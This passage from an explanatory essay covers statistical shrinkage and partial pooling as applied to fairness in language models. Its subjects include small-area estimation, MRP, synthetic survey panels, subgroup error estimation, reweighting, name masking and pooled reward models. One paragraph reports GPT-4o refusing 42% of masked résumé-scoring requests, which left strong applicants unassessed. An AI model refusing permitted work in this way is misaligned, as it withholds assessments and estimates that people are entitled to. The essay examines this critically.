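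The usual audit compares group averages, so it could easily miss this instability. The instability also doesn't look like pooling toward a group mean, which would shift the names in a group the same way. For the applicant, though, a rejection caused by an erratic response to a name is no less arbitrary than one caused by a consistent bias. All four models in that study were post-trained, so the study can't show which stage of training introduced the instability.

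### Exaggerated and ignored differences

Shrinkage pulls estimates for different groups closer together, but when researchers ask language models to describe groups, the answers often move further apart. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. In one, respondents place themselves on a scale from 1 (government health insurance) to 7 (private insurance). They asked six models where the Democratic and Republican parties stood and compared the answers with where each party's supporters had placed themselves.

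They measured exaggeration with a number γ:

predicted position = actual position + γ × (actual position − other party's position)

A γ of zero means no exaggeration. If one party's supporters average 5 and the other's average 3, a γ of 0.5 corresponds to an estimate of 6 for the first party. Shrinking both parties toward their common average of 4 would give a negative γ, between 0 and −0.5. All six models had a positive γ. GPT-4's was 0.89, and the others ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. Survey respondents answering the same question about the parties had a γ of 0.44.

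Comparing the models with human respondents is fairer than comparing γ with zero, because a party can hold more extreme positions than its average supporter, and an accurate answer about the party might then also give a γ above zero. The values varied a lot between the ten questions, so the gap between any single model and the human figure is uncertain. On a questionnaire about moral values, most models exaggerated again, but less, and Llama 3 8B did the opposite. These are older models, and the main experiment did not compare base models with post-trained ones.

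Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about the tendency to overestimate whatever sets a group apart. The warning cut a separate measure of stereotyping on the election questions by about three quarters in GPT-4 but raised it in Llama 3 8B. A general warning adds neither data nor a new target, so it shouldn't change a pooled estimate. The large change in GPT-4 suggests its first answer was not a stable estimate of what the groups think.

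Models can also ignore differences that matter. Wang and colleagues built a test of this ability, which they call difference awareness, with 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some questions are descriptive and have factual answers. The US military draft, for instance, applies to men but not women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. Other questions are normative and require a value judgement, such as whether calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness. They warn that existing methods for reducing bias may make it worse.

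Treating all groups alike amounts to complete pooling, which gives accurate estimates only when the groups don't differ in the relevant respect. The question about the draft requires no estimation, because one reliable statement of the law settles it. Data about the two groups can't settle the question about the insult, because the answer also depends on how much weight to give different harms. A correction that narrows every gap between groups would fail on both questions, although it might be right for choosing between two equally qualified applicants. Developers therefore need to state both the target of a correction and the kinds of question it covers.

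### Similarity inherited from the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that when a model gives everyone much the same answer, much of that similarity is already latent in the base model, though post-training often gets the blame. After each stage of post-training, they gave 100 open-ended requests to OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models, and collected 50 answers per request. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and reinforcement learning made them only a little more so.

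To find out whether the fine-tuning data caused this, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When asked for metaphors on those five topics, the model had a clear favourite image for each except hope, such as a river for time. The examples had taught the model the format of an answer, but the preference for rivers must have come from pretraining.

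Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the model's sixth most common choice, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. Deliberately odd images didn't catch on after one example. The odd image for time, a sandwich, took five to seven copies of the same example.

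This partly matches how a Bayesian learner with a strong prior would behave. When the prior probability is very low, a single example changes the learner's estimate little, and more examples change it more. But a statistician would count seven copies of one sentence only once, whereas fine-tuning gave the repetition extra weight, as in Kapatsinski's experiment.

Metaphors are very different from descriptions of people, and Fortier and colleagues did not test whether base models portray members of a group as alike. Still, their results make it less likely that more varied fine-tuning data alone would fix such a problem. If a base model strongly prefers one way of describing a Hispanic nurse, a few contrary examples may have no more effect than the sandwich did.

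This finding is compatible with the hiring experiment, even though different developers' models agreed much more there after post-training than before. Base models may already share preferences that their erratic answers to multiple-choice questions hide, in which case post-training would reveal existing agreement. Post-training could also create new agreement, because developers fine-tune on many of the same public datasets. Prompting each base model with a few worked examples before the hiring questions would help distinguish these explanations. Fortier and colleagues found that prompting alone can make base models converge on preferred answers much as post-trained models do.

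## How survey statisticians estimate for small groups

Government statisticians have used shrinkage for decades to produce official figures for places where a survey reached few people or none. They call this work small-area estimation, though an "area" can also be an age group or an occupation. Schumacher and Wakefield (2025), in *Small Area Estimation Methods for Multivariate Health and Demographic Outcomes*, name Rao and Molina's textbook *Small Area Estimation* (2015) as the standard reference. Statisticians in this field usually shrink toward a regression prediction rather than a plain average, and they have established practices for checking and publishing the results.

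### The Fay–Herriot model

The 1970 US census asked only a sample of households about income, so its income figures for the smallest places were very noisy. To improve the figures for places with fewer than 1,000 people, Fay and Herriot (1979) combined each place's own figure with a prediction from a regression. The combined figures had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, which would have removed the noise but also every real difference between places in the same county. The Census Bureau adopted the method, according to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), and *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes the model as still among the most widely used of its kind.

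In the model, the direct estimate for an area equals the true value plus sampling error with variance v. The true value equals the regression prediction plus a local difference with variance τ². The final estimate is

estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × regression prediction

where w is the usual pooling weight, τ² / (τ² + v). The difference from earlier examples is that τ² now measures how far true values lie from the regression's predictions, not from the overall mean.

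Suppose a survey estimates a small county's poverty rate at 30%, with a standard error of 8 points. The average over all counties is 13%, and true county rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points. A regression on tax and food-assistance records predicts 22% for this county, and true rates vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of only 2 points.

| Shrinkage target | Weight on the county's own survey | Estimate | Typical error (points) |
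|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 30.0% | 8.0 |
| Average of all counties (13%) | 0.36 | 19.1% | 4.8 |
| Regression prediction (22%) | 0.06 | 22.5% | 1.9 |

The regression cuts the error by more than half compared with shrinking toward the average. But the county's own respondents now contribute only 6% of the estimate, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the regression.

Fay and Herriot estimated τ² from the data. If there are m areas and the regression has p coefficients, they looked for the τ² that makes

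sum over areas of (direct estimate − prediction)² / (v + τ²) = m − p

Each term averages roughly 1 when τ² is right. When the direct estimates lie closer to the predictions than sampling error alone would put them, no positive τ² solves the equation. Fay and Herriot then set τ² to zero, which gives the regression all the weight. With few areas this can happen by chance, and the final estimates then lose whatever local differences exist.

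The weights also depend on v, which the model treats as known. In practice, statisticians estimate it from the same small samples, and *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) notes that they traditionally smooth these variances before using them. The problem is worst in areas with the least data. In *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025), the survey formula gave no variance, or one at or near zero, for 12 of 300 areas. A variance of zero would give the direct estimate a weight of 1 when it should have almost none. The researchers avoided this by adding to each of those areas an imaginary group of respondents with the surrounding region's average rate.

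Ignoring how a survey chose its respondents makes v too small, much as counting copied articles separately does. Surveys often interview several households in the same village, and neighbours resemble each other. Schumacher and Wakefield estimated the average height-for-age score of young children in Kenya. The standard error was 0.0099 when they ignored the survey design and 0.016 when they allowed for it, so the sample was only as informative as a simple random sample less than two fifths its size.

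### How much a regression target answers

One complaint is that group means are crude. Shrinking toward the group mean of 14% gave a rare name with a true rate of 9% an estimate of about 13.9%. If other known characteristics of the name predicted a rate of 10%, and true rates were typically within a percentage point of such predictions, shrinking toward the prediction would instead give an estimate of about 10%.

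Adding covariates can also reduce the role of group membership. If an employer's regression for job performance includes qualifications and experience, the group coefficient may be close to zero. In that case, the group average was a poor substitute for facts about the applicants.

But a regression prediction is still an average over people or places with the same recorded characteristics, so its errors about people who differ in unrecorded ways still repeat from one employer to the next. Covariates can also be proxies for a group, as postcodes often are, or reflect past unfairness, as job rank can. And better covariates don't answer the objection in *Manhart*, which was to using group averages, even accurate ones.

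### Official standards and US poverty figures

The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates (SAIPE) are a good example of official practice because the Department of Education uses them to distribute federal money to schools under the Title I programme. The Census Bureau (2026) published 2024 estimates for 3,143 counties and 13,126 school districts, with county poverty rates from 3.8% to 55.7%. The Census Bureau's *Use of ACS Data to Produce SAIPE Model-Based Estimates of Poverty* traces the series back to 1993 and identifies the state and county models as Fay–Herriot models.

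The direct estimates come from the American Community Survey, which samples over three million addresses a year. The Census Bureau's *2010–2024 County-Level Estimation Details* documents every covariate. For the total number of poor people in a county, these are

- the number of people on tax returns with incomes below the poverty line;
- the number of people receiving food assistance;
- the population;
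- the number of people on all tax returns;
- the number of poor people in the 2000 census.

This kind of documentation lets outsiders see what a county's shrinkage target depends on and object to it. For instance, a county where many poor families neither file taxes nor claim food assistance has good reason to question its figure.

The regression uses logarithms of all these counts because the number of poor people ranges from zero in some counties to over a million in the largest. The Bureau argues that, on the log scale, the errors for all counties plausibly come from the same distribution. This is a weaker form of exchangeability, because the counties themselves can be as different as Los Angeles and a ranching county in Montana, as long as nothing known distinguishes their departures from the regression.

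Each modelled estimate comes with a 90% confidence interval that covers both sampling error and uncertainty about the model. The Bureau leaves out uncertainty in the shrinkage weights, after finding that its effect was negligible.

The Bureau also makes the small figures agree with larger, more reliable ones. If the modelled counts for a state's counties add up to 98,000 poor people and the state estimate is 100,000, it multiplies every county's count by 100/98. State figures must also add up to the survey's direct national estimate, and the Bureau calculates school district figures as shares of their county's total. Scaling the county counts removes an error that affects every county in a state by the same proportion. But it changes accurate counts along with inaccurate ones, and it doesn't correct errors that cancel out within a state.

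Statisticians can look for errors of that sort by comparing the model's predictions with the direct estimates. Slud, a statistician at the Bureau, reports that a National Academy of Sciences panel judged the child-poverty model partly by how well it fitted the survey's own estimates and partly by external criteria. As with Medicare's hospital ratings, such a comparison reveals little about one small county but can expose an error shared by many similar counties. If the direct estimates for remote rural counties are mostly above the model's predictions, the regression is underestimating child poverty in those counties.

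Agencies also withhold estimates based on too little data. The Census Bureau doesn't publish one-year direct estimates for counties with fewer than about 65,000 people. According to its *Estimation Strategy*, the published estimates cover about 26% of counties, which hold roughly 85% of the population. The unpublished estimates still go into the model, because allocating funds fairly requires estimates for the same year in every county.

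The Bureau withholds direct estimates based on small samples but publishes a modelled estimate for every county, even where the survey contributes nothing. If a county's sample contains no poor children, the child-poverty estimate gives the regression a weight of 1, partly because zero has no logarithm. Slud points out that the method discards the data from such counties. Finding no poor children among several hundred is good evidence of low poverty, so the model probably overstates poverty in some of these places.

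Schumacher and Wakefield summarise the usual advice on choosing a method. Direct estimates are best when the sample is large enough to make their uncertainty acceptable. Area-level models such as Fay–Herriot reduce the variance, but their smoothing introduces some bias. If the direct estimates are too unreliable to use in an area-level model, statisticians have to model individual responses, which takes more assumptions and care.

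### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is the best-known method that models individual responses. Gelman and Little developed the regression part of the method in 1997, and Park, Gelman and Bafumi used MRP in 2004 to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls.

The statistician first divides the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree in Ohio. A multilevel regression then predicts the answer in every cell. It has a separate term for each age band, education level and state, and partial pooling pulls these terms together where there are few respondents. A cell with no respondents still gets a prediction, from other women, other graduates and other Ohioans. In the second step, poststratification, the statistician averages the predictions using each cell's population count:

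estimate for an area = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …) / (N₁ + N₂ + …)

Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j and pⱼ is the prediction for that cell.

The second step corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other adults in a state support a policy. If 70% of the poll's respondents are graduates but only 40% of the state's adults are, the raw result is 54% and the poststratified result is 48%.

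In MRP, the regression reduces noise by pooling. Poststratification removes the slant that comes from having the wrong mix of people in the sample, but only for characteristics with reliable population counts. If the graduates who answer polls differ from those who don't, the 60% is wrong even after reweighting.

### Simulated respondents as a source of data

Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys in the voice of invented people, partly to cover groups that real surveys miss. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compares this with standard small-area methods. Kim divided the 8,675 respondents to a Korean survey of media habits into 14 groups by sex and seven age bands. He then drew samples of 50 to 800 people, 200 of each size, and tried to recover each group's rates of using YouTube, messaging apps and other services.

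Kim preregistered the ten methods and the rule for declaring a winner. He had already analysed the same data and run a pilot with 100 respondents, so he doesn't count his predictions as blind. Each estimate is for a single cell, so poststratification changes nothing and his version of MRP tests only partial pooling.

With 100 respondents, the average error was 10.9 percentage points for direct estimates and 6.5 for MRP. Kim estimates that direct estimation would need about 384 respondents to match MRP's accuracy with 100. He had expected direct estimation to catch up somewhere between 200 and 400 respondents, but at 800 its average error was still 4.7 points, compared with 3.0 for MRP.

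The simulated answers came from two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE, which played characters from a public set of Korean personas. To test how well these answers could make up for a missing group, Kim removed each group from the sample in turn and estimated it from the rest. The table gives the average error for the missing groups, in percentage points.

| Method | 50 respondents | 200 respondents | 800 respondents |
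|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all respondents | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| EXAONE panel as fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| EXAONE panel with bias correction | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| MRP with EXAONE panel as covariate | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| MRP with Gemini panel as covariate | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

The third row doesn't improve with more data, and the algebra shows why. This method takes the panel's rate for a group, p₀, and treats it as worth κ respondents. If y of the group's n real respondents use a service, the estimate is

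(y + κ × p₀) / (n + κ)

When a group has no respondents, y and n are both zero and the estimate is p₀, whatever the other groups answer. The Gemini panel was stuck at 13.7 points for the same reason. Last year's survey was also stuck when Kim used it as a fixed prior, but this did no harm because its figures were accurate. In each case someone chose the target for the missing group in advance, and even evidence that the source was wrong about every other group couldn't change it.

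When the panel's rates are used as a covariate, the regression estimates their coefficient from the observed groups. If the panel exaggerates everyone's use of YouTube but correctly shows older people using it less, the regression can keep the age pattern and discard the exaggeration. Bias correction also uses the observed groups, to estimate the panel's error and subtract it from the panel's rates. But it assumes that the error changes linearly with age, and it became less accurate than MRP as the samples grew.

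The covariate result is promising but less secure than the rest. Kim built that version after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory. The EXAONE panel helped consistently only with samples of 50 or 100 respondents, and by less than a point. A version of MRP with a better model of age eliminated that gain, while the Gemini panel still helped with samples of up to 400. Kim also removed only one group at a time, so when women in their twenties were missing, the estimates could still draw on men in their twenties. No method in the table clearly beat reusing the previous year's full survey, which had an error of 3.7 points.

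The personas also had a gap, since none was younger than 19, while the survey's youngest group ran from 10 to 19. Only 15.5% of that group's members were 19. The EXAONE panel's estimates for the group differed from its real rates by 11.8 points, but from the real rates of 19-year-olds by 7.5 points, a rough figure because only 75 respondents were 19. Kim missed the gap when he registered the study, although the personas' documentation would have revealed it. A simulated panel produces a confident-looking number for a group even when no one in its source belongs to that group.

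None of the methods gave reliable error margins. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 52% to 91% of the time, depending on the method and the test. For MRP with every group in the sample, this coverage fell from 86% with 50 respondents to 82% with 800. More data made the intervals narrower but did not remove the error caused by the model's simplified assumptions. Coverage was worst for services that almost everyone or almost no one used. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because MRP ignored the survey weights and the true rates included them.

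An agency that publishes an interval with every estimate has to check that the intervals contain the true value as often as stated. This is harder when a more flexible model replaces the regression. In *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) note that researchers have tried random forests and similar methods in small-area estimation, but that the field has no well-developed general framework for producing valid error margins with them.

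### Measuring a model's errors on small groups

A developer who wants to know whether a model works equally well for everyone has to estimate its error rate for each group in a test set, and faces the same shortage of data. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members. Evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into a category called "other".

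Herlihy and colleagues instead predict each group's score with a regression that has terms for age, race, gender and clinical history, plus a separate term for each of the 32 groups. A penalty on the size of the coefficients controls the pooling. With no penalty, the method returns each group's own average, and with a very large one it gives every group the same value. The researchers choose the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest.

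Their penalty is the lasso, which sets small coefficients to exactly zero. If the other coefficients stay fixed, a group's own term remains at zero unless its average differs from the prediction by more than

λσ² / (2n)

where λ is the penalty, σ² the variance of a single observation and n the size of the group. The threshold for a group of six is 100 times as high as for a group of 600. Beyond the threshold, the lasso subtracts a constant amount instead of a constant proportion, so it shrinks extreme groups proportionally less, much like the double exponential prior for exceptional baseball players.

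The researchers drew test sets from a pool of about 74,000 hospital admissions, so they could check the estimates against nearly exact values. Structured regression was far more accurate than separate averages for groups of 25 or fewer. The James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes did about as well, so most of the benefit comes from shrinkage itself. The intervals from structured regression had close to the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than those for separate averages.

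*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a hierarchical model in which a group's error rate is the sum of an overall level, an effect for each characteristic, an effect for each combination, and so on. It uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate to set how much each kind of effect varies. This formula estimates the total error of a shrinkage rule from the data, without requiring the true values.

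A simple case shows how this works. Take k measurements with a noise variance of 1, let S be the sum of their squares, and multiply each measurement by w. The estimated total error is

(1 − w)² × S − k + 2kw

This expression is smallest when w = 1 − k/S, the same fraction as the right-angled triangle gave for James and Stein's problem. SureMap minimises a similar expression over several variances at once.

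In one test, Llama 3 70B predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. SureMap estimated the model's error rates by race, sex and age more accurately than separate averages for each group, structured regression or a James–Stein estimator, with the largest gains for small groups. It was also the most accurate on diabetes records, but only matched the James–Stein estimator on speech recordings.

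SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model, which need to share only group averages and counts. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californians and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. Compared with separate averages, SureMap halved the error of a typical state's estimates and did worse in only two. It also reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in each of 20 sets of speech recordings.

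These figures come from small samples of larger datasets, and pooling helps most when samples are small. The researchers also left out any group with fewer than 40 members in the full data, because they had no trustworthy value to compare with. That was unavoidable, but the tests therefore don't cover the rarest groups, for which an evaluator would rely on pooling most.

### When a pooled score hides a failure

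Pooling makes groups look more alike, which is a drawback when the goal is to find out whether a model treats them differently. Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates are biased toward showing less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is.

Suppose a model's error rate averages 10% across groups, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the pooling weight is again n/(n + 100). One group has 25 people in the test set, and the model's true error rate for them is 30%. Their direct estimate will average 30%, but their pooled estimate will average only 14%. A developer scanning the pooled estimates would see a group slightly worse than the rest and probably wouldn't investigate.

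Khodak and colleagues recommend looking at the confidence intervals as well as the estimates. That helps only if the intervals don't rely on the assumption that caused the problem. In this example, a 95% interval from the same hierarchical model would run from about 9% to 19%, because under that model a true rate of 30% is nearly seven standard deviations from the mean and so practically impossible. An interval from the group's own 25 cases would run from about 12% to 48%, which is very wide but contains the true rate and gives the developer a reason to investigate.

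A method with good average accuracy can still be badly wrong about one group. In Kim's tests on missing groups, the fixed EXAONE prior had the worst average error, but with small samples its worst single estimate was off by 42 points, compared with 50 for MRP. Adding up the errors over all small groups and comparing the total with the model's predictions would catch a failure common to small groups, as it did for hospitals, but one failing group among dozens would barely change the total.

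When data are scarce, a significance test can also find no difference between groups even if one exists. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in how often the hospital's model missed patients who were later readmitted. Because the intervals were so wide, they call the result inconclusive and say it is not evidence of equal performance.

Related observations can cause the opposite mistake. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed tests of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from just 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, the systems' error rates for Black men differed from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict. When they used one average per speaker instead, the evidence for that difference disappeared, though the effects of race and gender remained.

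*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), evaluation software for medical imaging, scores each group separately, without pooling. It reports an interval for every group's score and corrects for the number of comparisons, since a search through hundreds of groups will turn up some differences by chance. In a test on chest X-rays, racial groups did not differ significantly in how well the model ranked healthy patients above sick ones, but they did differ in how often it misclassified sick patients as healthy, because the same cut-off score affected the groups differently. A developer who checked only the ranking would have missed this difference, with or without shrinkage.

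The software also lets users set a minimum group size. This avoids erratic scores, but the report then omits any group below the minimum, whereas pooling would give that group a score close to the average. In either case a reader could conclude that nothing is wrong. Listing the group's number of cases, direct estimate and pooled estimate would show how little evidence there is. Only testing more people from that group would fix the problem. In the example, another 75 cases would raise the average pooled estimate from 14% to 20% and narrow the direct interval to roughly 21% to 39%.

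## Which corrections are statistically defensible

A statistician can defend a correction by showing that it reduces the expected error in estimating a stated quantity. A developer can also defend one as a declared rule and accept the error it adds. Developers often offer neither defence for their corrections to language models, so we have to work out which quantity each correction would estimate if we treated it as an estimate.

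### Reweighting the training data

Developers can give extra weight to training examples from an underrepresented group. Full reweighting makes each group count according to its share of the population the model will serve, as poststratification does for a poll. It targets the model's average error over that population.

Reweighting training data to match the population increases variance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples come from a group that makes up 30% of the population. Full reweighting counts each of them almost four times as heavily as each example from outside the group, so the chance details of those 100 have much more influence on the model.

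Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive a compromise. Let λ be the weight the group gets in training, p its share of the population and q its share of the training data. The training data contain n₁ examples from the group and n₀ from everyone else. For a class of mathematically well-behaved models, the extra error from imperfect training is at most

A × (λ − p)² + B × (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

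The first term is the penalty for training on the wrong mix, and A is larger when the groups need different predictions. The second term is variance, and B reflects how strongly single examples affect the model. Completing the square shows that the variance is lowest when every example counts equally, which means λ = q:

λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀ = (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) × (λ − q)² + 1/(n₁ + n₀)

The bound is therefore the sum of two parabolas, one lowest at p and the other at q. The minimum lies between them:

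λ = (1 − γ) × p + γ × q, where γ = B(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) / (A + B(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

If a group makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the population, and γ is 0.4 for illustration, the best weight for the group is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. This weight removes 84% of the penalty for the wrong mix and adds only 36% as much variance as full reweighting would.

With ten times as much data, γ would fall to about 0.06 and the weight would rise to almost 29%. Unlike ordinary pooling, this correction gets stronger as data accumulate. It should, because the wrong mix is a source of bias, and the only reason to limit the correction is the noise from having few examples of the group.

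Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on two standard datasets with simple statistical classifiers, not language models. Adult contains census records for predicting who earns over $50,000, and COMPAS contains defendants' records for predicting who will reoffend. They made women (in Adult) and Black defendants (in COMPAS) 10% of the training data and half of the test data. The compromise raised accuracy from 82.8% to 83.1% on Adult and from 65.2% to 66.8% on COMPAS. Full reweighting came within about 0.3 points of the compromise.

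The compromise had a clearer advantage over full reweighting when only five of 500 training records described women. The compromise scored 82.3%, no reweighting 82.1% and full reweighting 81.3%. Five records are too few to get half the total weight, and no reweighting worked almost as well as the compromise.

The derivation assumes that developers know each example's group and the population shares, and that the training data represent each group accurately. Web text doesn't meet the last condition. If most text about a group comes from crime reports, reweighting gives those reports more influence. Weighting a passage fourfold also resembles repeating it, and Chai and Xiong found that concentrating repeats on fewer passages made predictions worse. The method is better suited to preference ratings from known raters than to pretraining text.

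### Masking and swapping names

Masking removes names from a model's input. Swapping exchanges names in the training examples so that every name appears in the same contexts. Both amount to complete pooling across names, because they give no weight to the data on any individual name. Complete pooling is sound when the name should carry no information, as in most hiring decisions.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese résumés under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of this gap, but the design almost guaranteed that result because the two versions of each résumé were identical except for the name.

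Real applicants differ in ways besides their names that reveal their group. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to an ethnic group, and 60% of them list a certain language on their CV, compared with 3% of other applicants. With the name removed, a CV that lists the language still has an 83% chance of coming from a member of the group.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of leakage with 4,000 variants of 100 résumés without names, set in Singapore. The variants differed in languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking them to explain their decisions sometimes increased the bias.

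Grammar can reveal gender too. In German, the job title *Lehrerin* already identifies a teacher as a woman. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), an audit of German résumés written by language models, notes that most earlier research covers English, where grammatical gender matters comparatively little.

An employer could remove these cues as well, but a language may be a qualification for the job. Deleting it to hide the applicant's group would discard evidence about the applicant.

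Complete pooling is wrong when the name is relevant to the question. An average over all names doesn't help a user who asks how to pronounce Siobhán. A surname can also suggest which language a letter writer speaks, or an ancestry that matters for genetic screening, although asking the person is better in both cases.

Swapping names throughout the pretraining text would also corrupt facts, such as by giving one person's birthplace to someone else. Swapping is safer in invented examples, like practice CVs, where no fact depends on the name.

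### Equal treatment by rule

Some developers and employers tell a model to ignore group membership. This instruction is a declared constraint, so it needs no statistical justification, but it works only if the model follows it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, the standardised gap in favour of women fell only from 0.38 to 0.29 in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and rose from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama 3.3.

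A stricter rule requires a model to give favourable predictions to the same share of each group. Imposing it amounts to estimating that the groups don't differ. In Asiaee and Aryan's test on the Adult dataset, adding this rule after the compromise reweighting lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.5%. That loss matters if the purpose is to forecast incomes. If the predictions decide who gets an opportunity, an institution may reasonably accept the loss, and Asiaee and Aryan warn against using such figures to argue that fairness constraints are unnecessary.

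Their results also show how a poor baseline can hide the accuracy lost to the equal-share rule. When only 5% of the training records described women, the rule appeared to raise accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. But the compromise reweighting alone reached 77.5%, so the rule had only partly made up for the wrong mix of records. The size of this effect is doubtful, because the uncorrected model scored 82.3% in a harsher test with the same number of records.

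Refusing to answer discards more evidence than any other rule. GPT-4o refused 42% of Hoffstedde and colleagues' requests after masking, because the masking software conflicted with the model's safety filter. An applicant whose CV triggers a refusal gets no assessment, however strong the record. A developer can defend refusing to rank ethnic groups by worth, since no data could answer that question, but refusing to compare two groups' disease rates withholds an estimate that a doctor may need.

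Models also apply equal treatment when nobody has specified it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise relevant group differences, but fall back on equal treatment when one answer has to settle both whether a difference matters and what follows from it. They have the model first state whether group membership should affect the judgement and then decide accordingly.

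They compared this procedure with four other prompting methods on ten models, using the value questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The procedure scored highest in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, even though one rival prompt included examples from the test set. But the score covers only questions where differences are supposed to matter, so a model that always treated groups differently could also do well. A second score that penalises unwarranted differences is also needed.

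Some of the benchmark's correct answers are also disputable. One question asks whether there should be a conscious effort to raise the representation of Black or white Americans among college teachers. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented. Data can show that they are underrepresented, but not whether this justifies such an effort.

Asking about relevance first is still good practice because it shows which rule the model is applying, but it doesn't ensure a good decision. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the first step, the final decisions did not always improve and sometimes got worse.

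### Preference models that share data between groups

Ordinary reward models pool all raters completely, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that these models consistently favoured some social groups' opinions over others'.

Training a separate reward model for each group applies no shrinkage at all. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three groups of 20 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Agreement with the raters' choices rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. Because the groups were the same size, the experiment doesn't show what happens when one group has far less data than the others.

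*SharedRep-RLHF* does test small groups. In its method, groups share features such as brevity, but each group has its own weights on them. The paper compares this method with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits each group separately. Both methods then train the language model to serve whichever group has the lowest reward. The table shows the minority's average score on two tasks, where higher is better.

| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, separate | Film reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
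|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When the true preferences were known, the scores were 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths. Sharing information across groups moved the smallest groups' scores closer to these, as theory predicts, but it did worse than separate models on maths once the minority supplied 15% of the data.

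Partial pooling should not lose in this way, because it relies mainly on a group's own data when there is plenty of it. *SharedRep-RLHF* restricts every group to weighted averages of the shared features, however much data the group has, which may explain the reversal. Random variation between training runs could also explain it, since the separate model's maths score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when its minority data increased fivefold. The groups' preferences were also simple formulas that overlapped by design, and real groups may have less in common.

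*PAFO* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on everyone's data and continues training it on the minority's. As with the gradual learner described earlier, the model can move further from its starting point when the group has more examples, and repeated passes over those examples weaken the pooling.

*PEBS* estimates the pooling weight from the data, but pools individual raters instead of groups. For each of 1,394 people who rated answers from 0 to 100, it fits a line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating. It then shrinks the line's slope and offset toward the average rater's. The typical error on unseen ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 after shrinkage.

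Partial pooling did worse than the common line when a rater had supplied about three ratings but better once there were five, so *PEBS* recommends waiting for five before using it. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to match the common line.

Most of the gain came from the offsets, which account for some people giving higher marks than others. Because a line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order, the method did not change how accurately it predicted which of two answers a rater prefers, which stayed at 68.3%. For the same reason, it would not help a minority whose members want different answers. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. The paper recommends a separate audit of minority raters, because the estimates for those with few ratings are shrunk the most.

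Group averages would have been poor shrinkage targets in that case. Of six characteristics, including age and education, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

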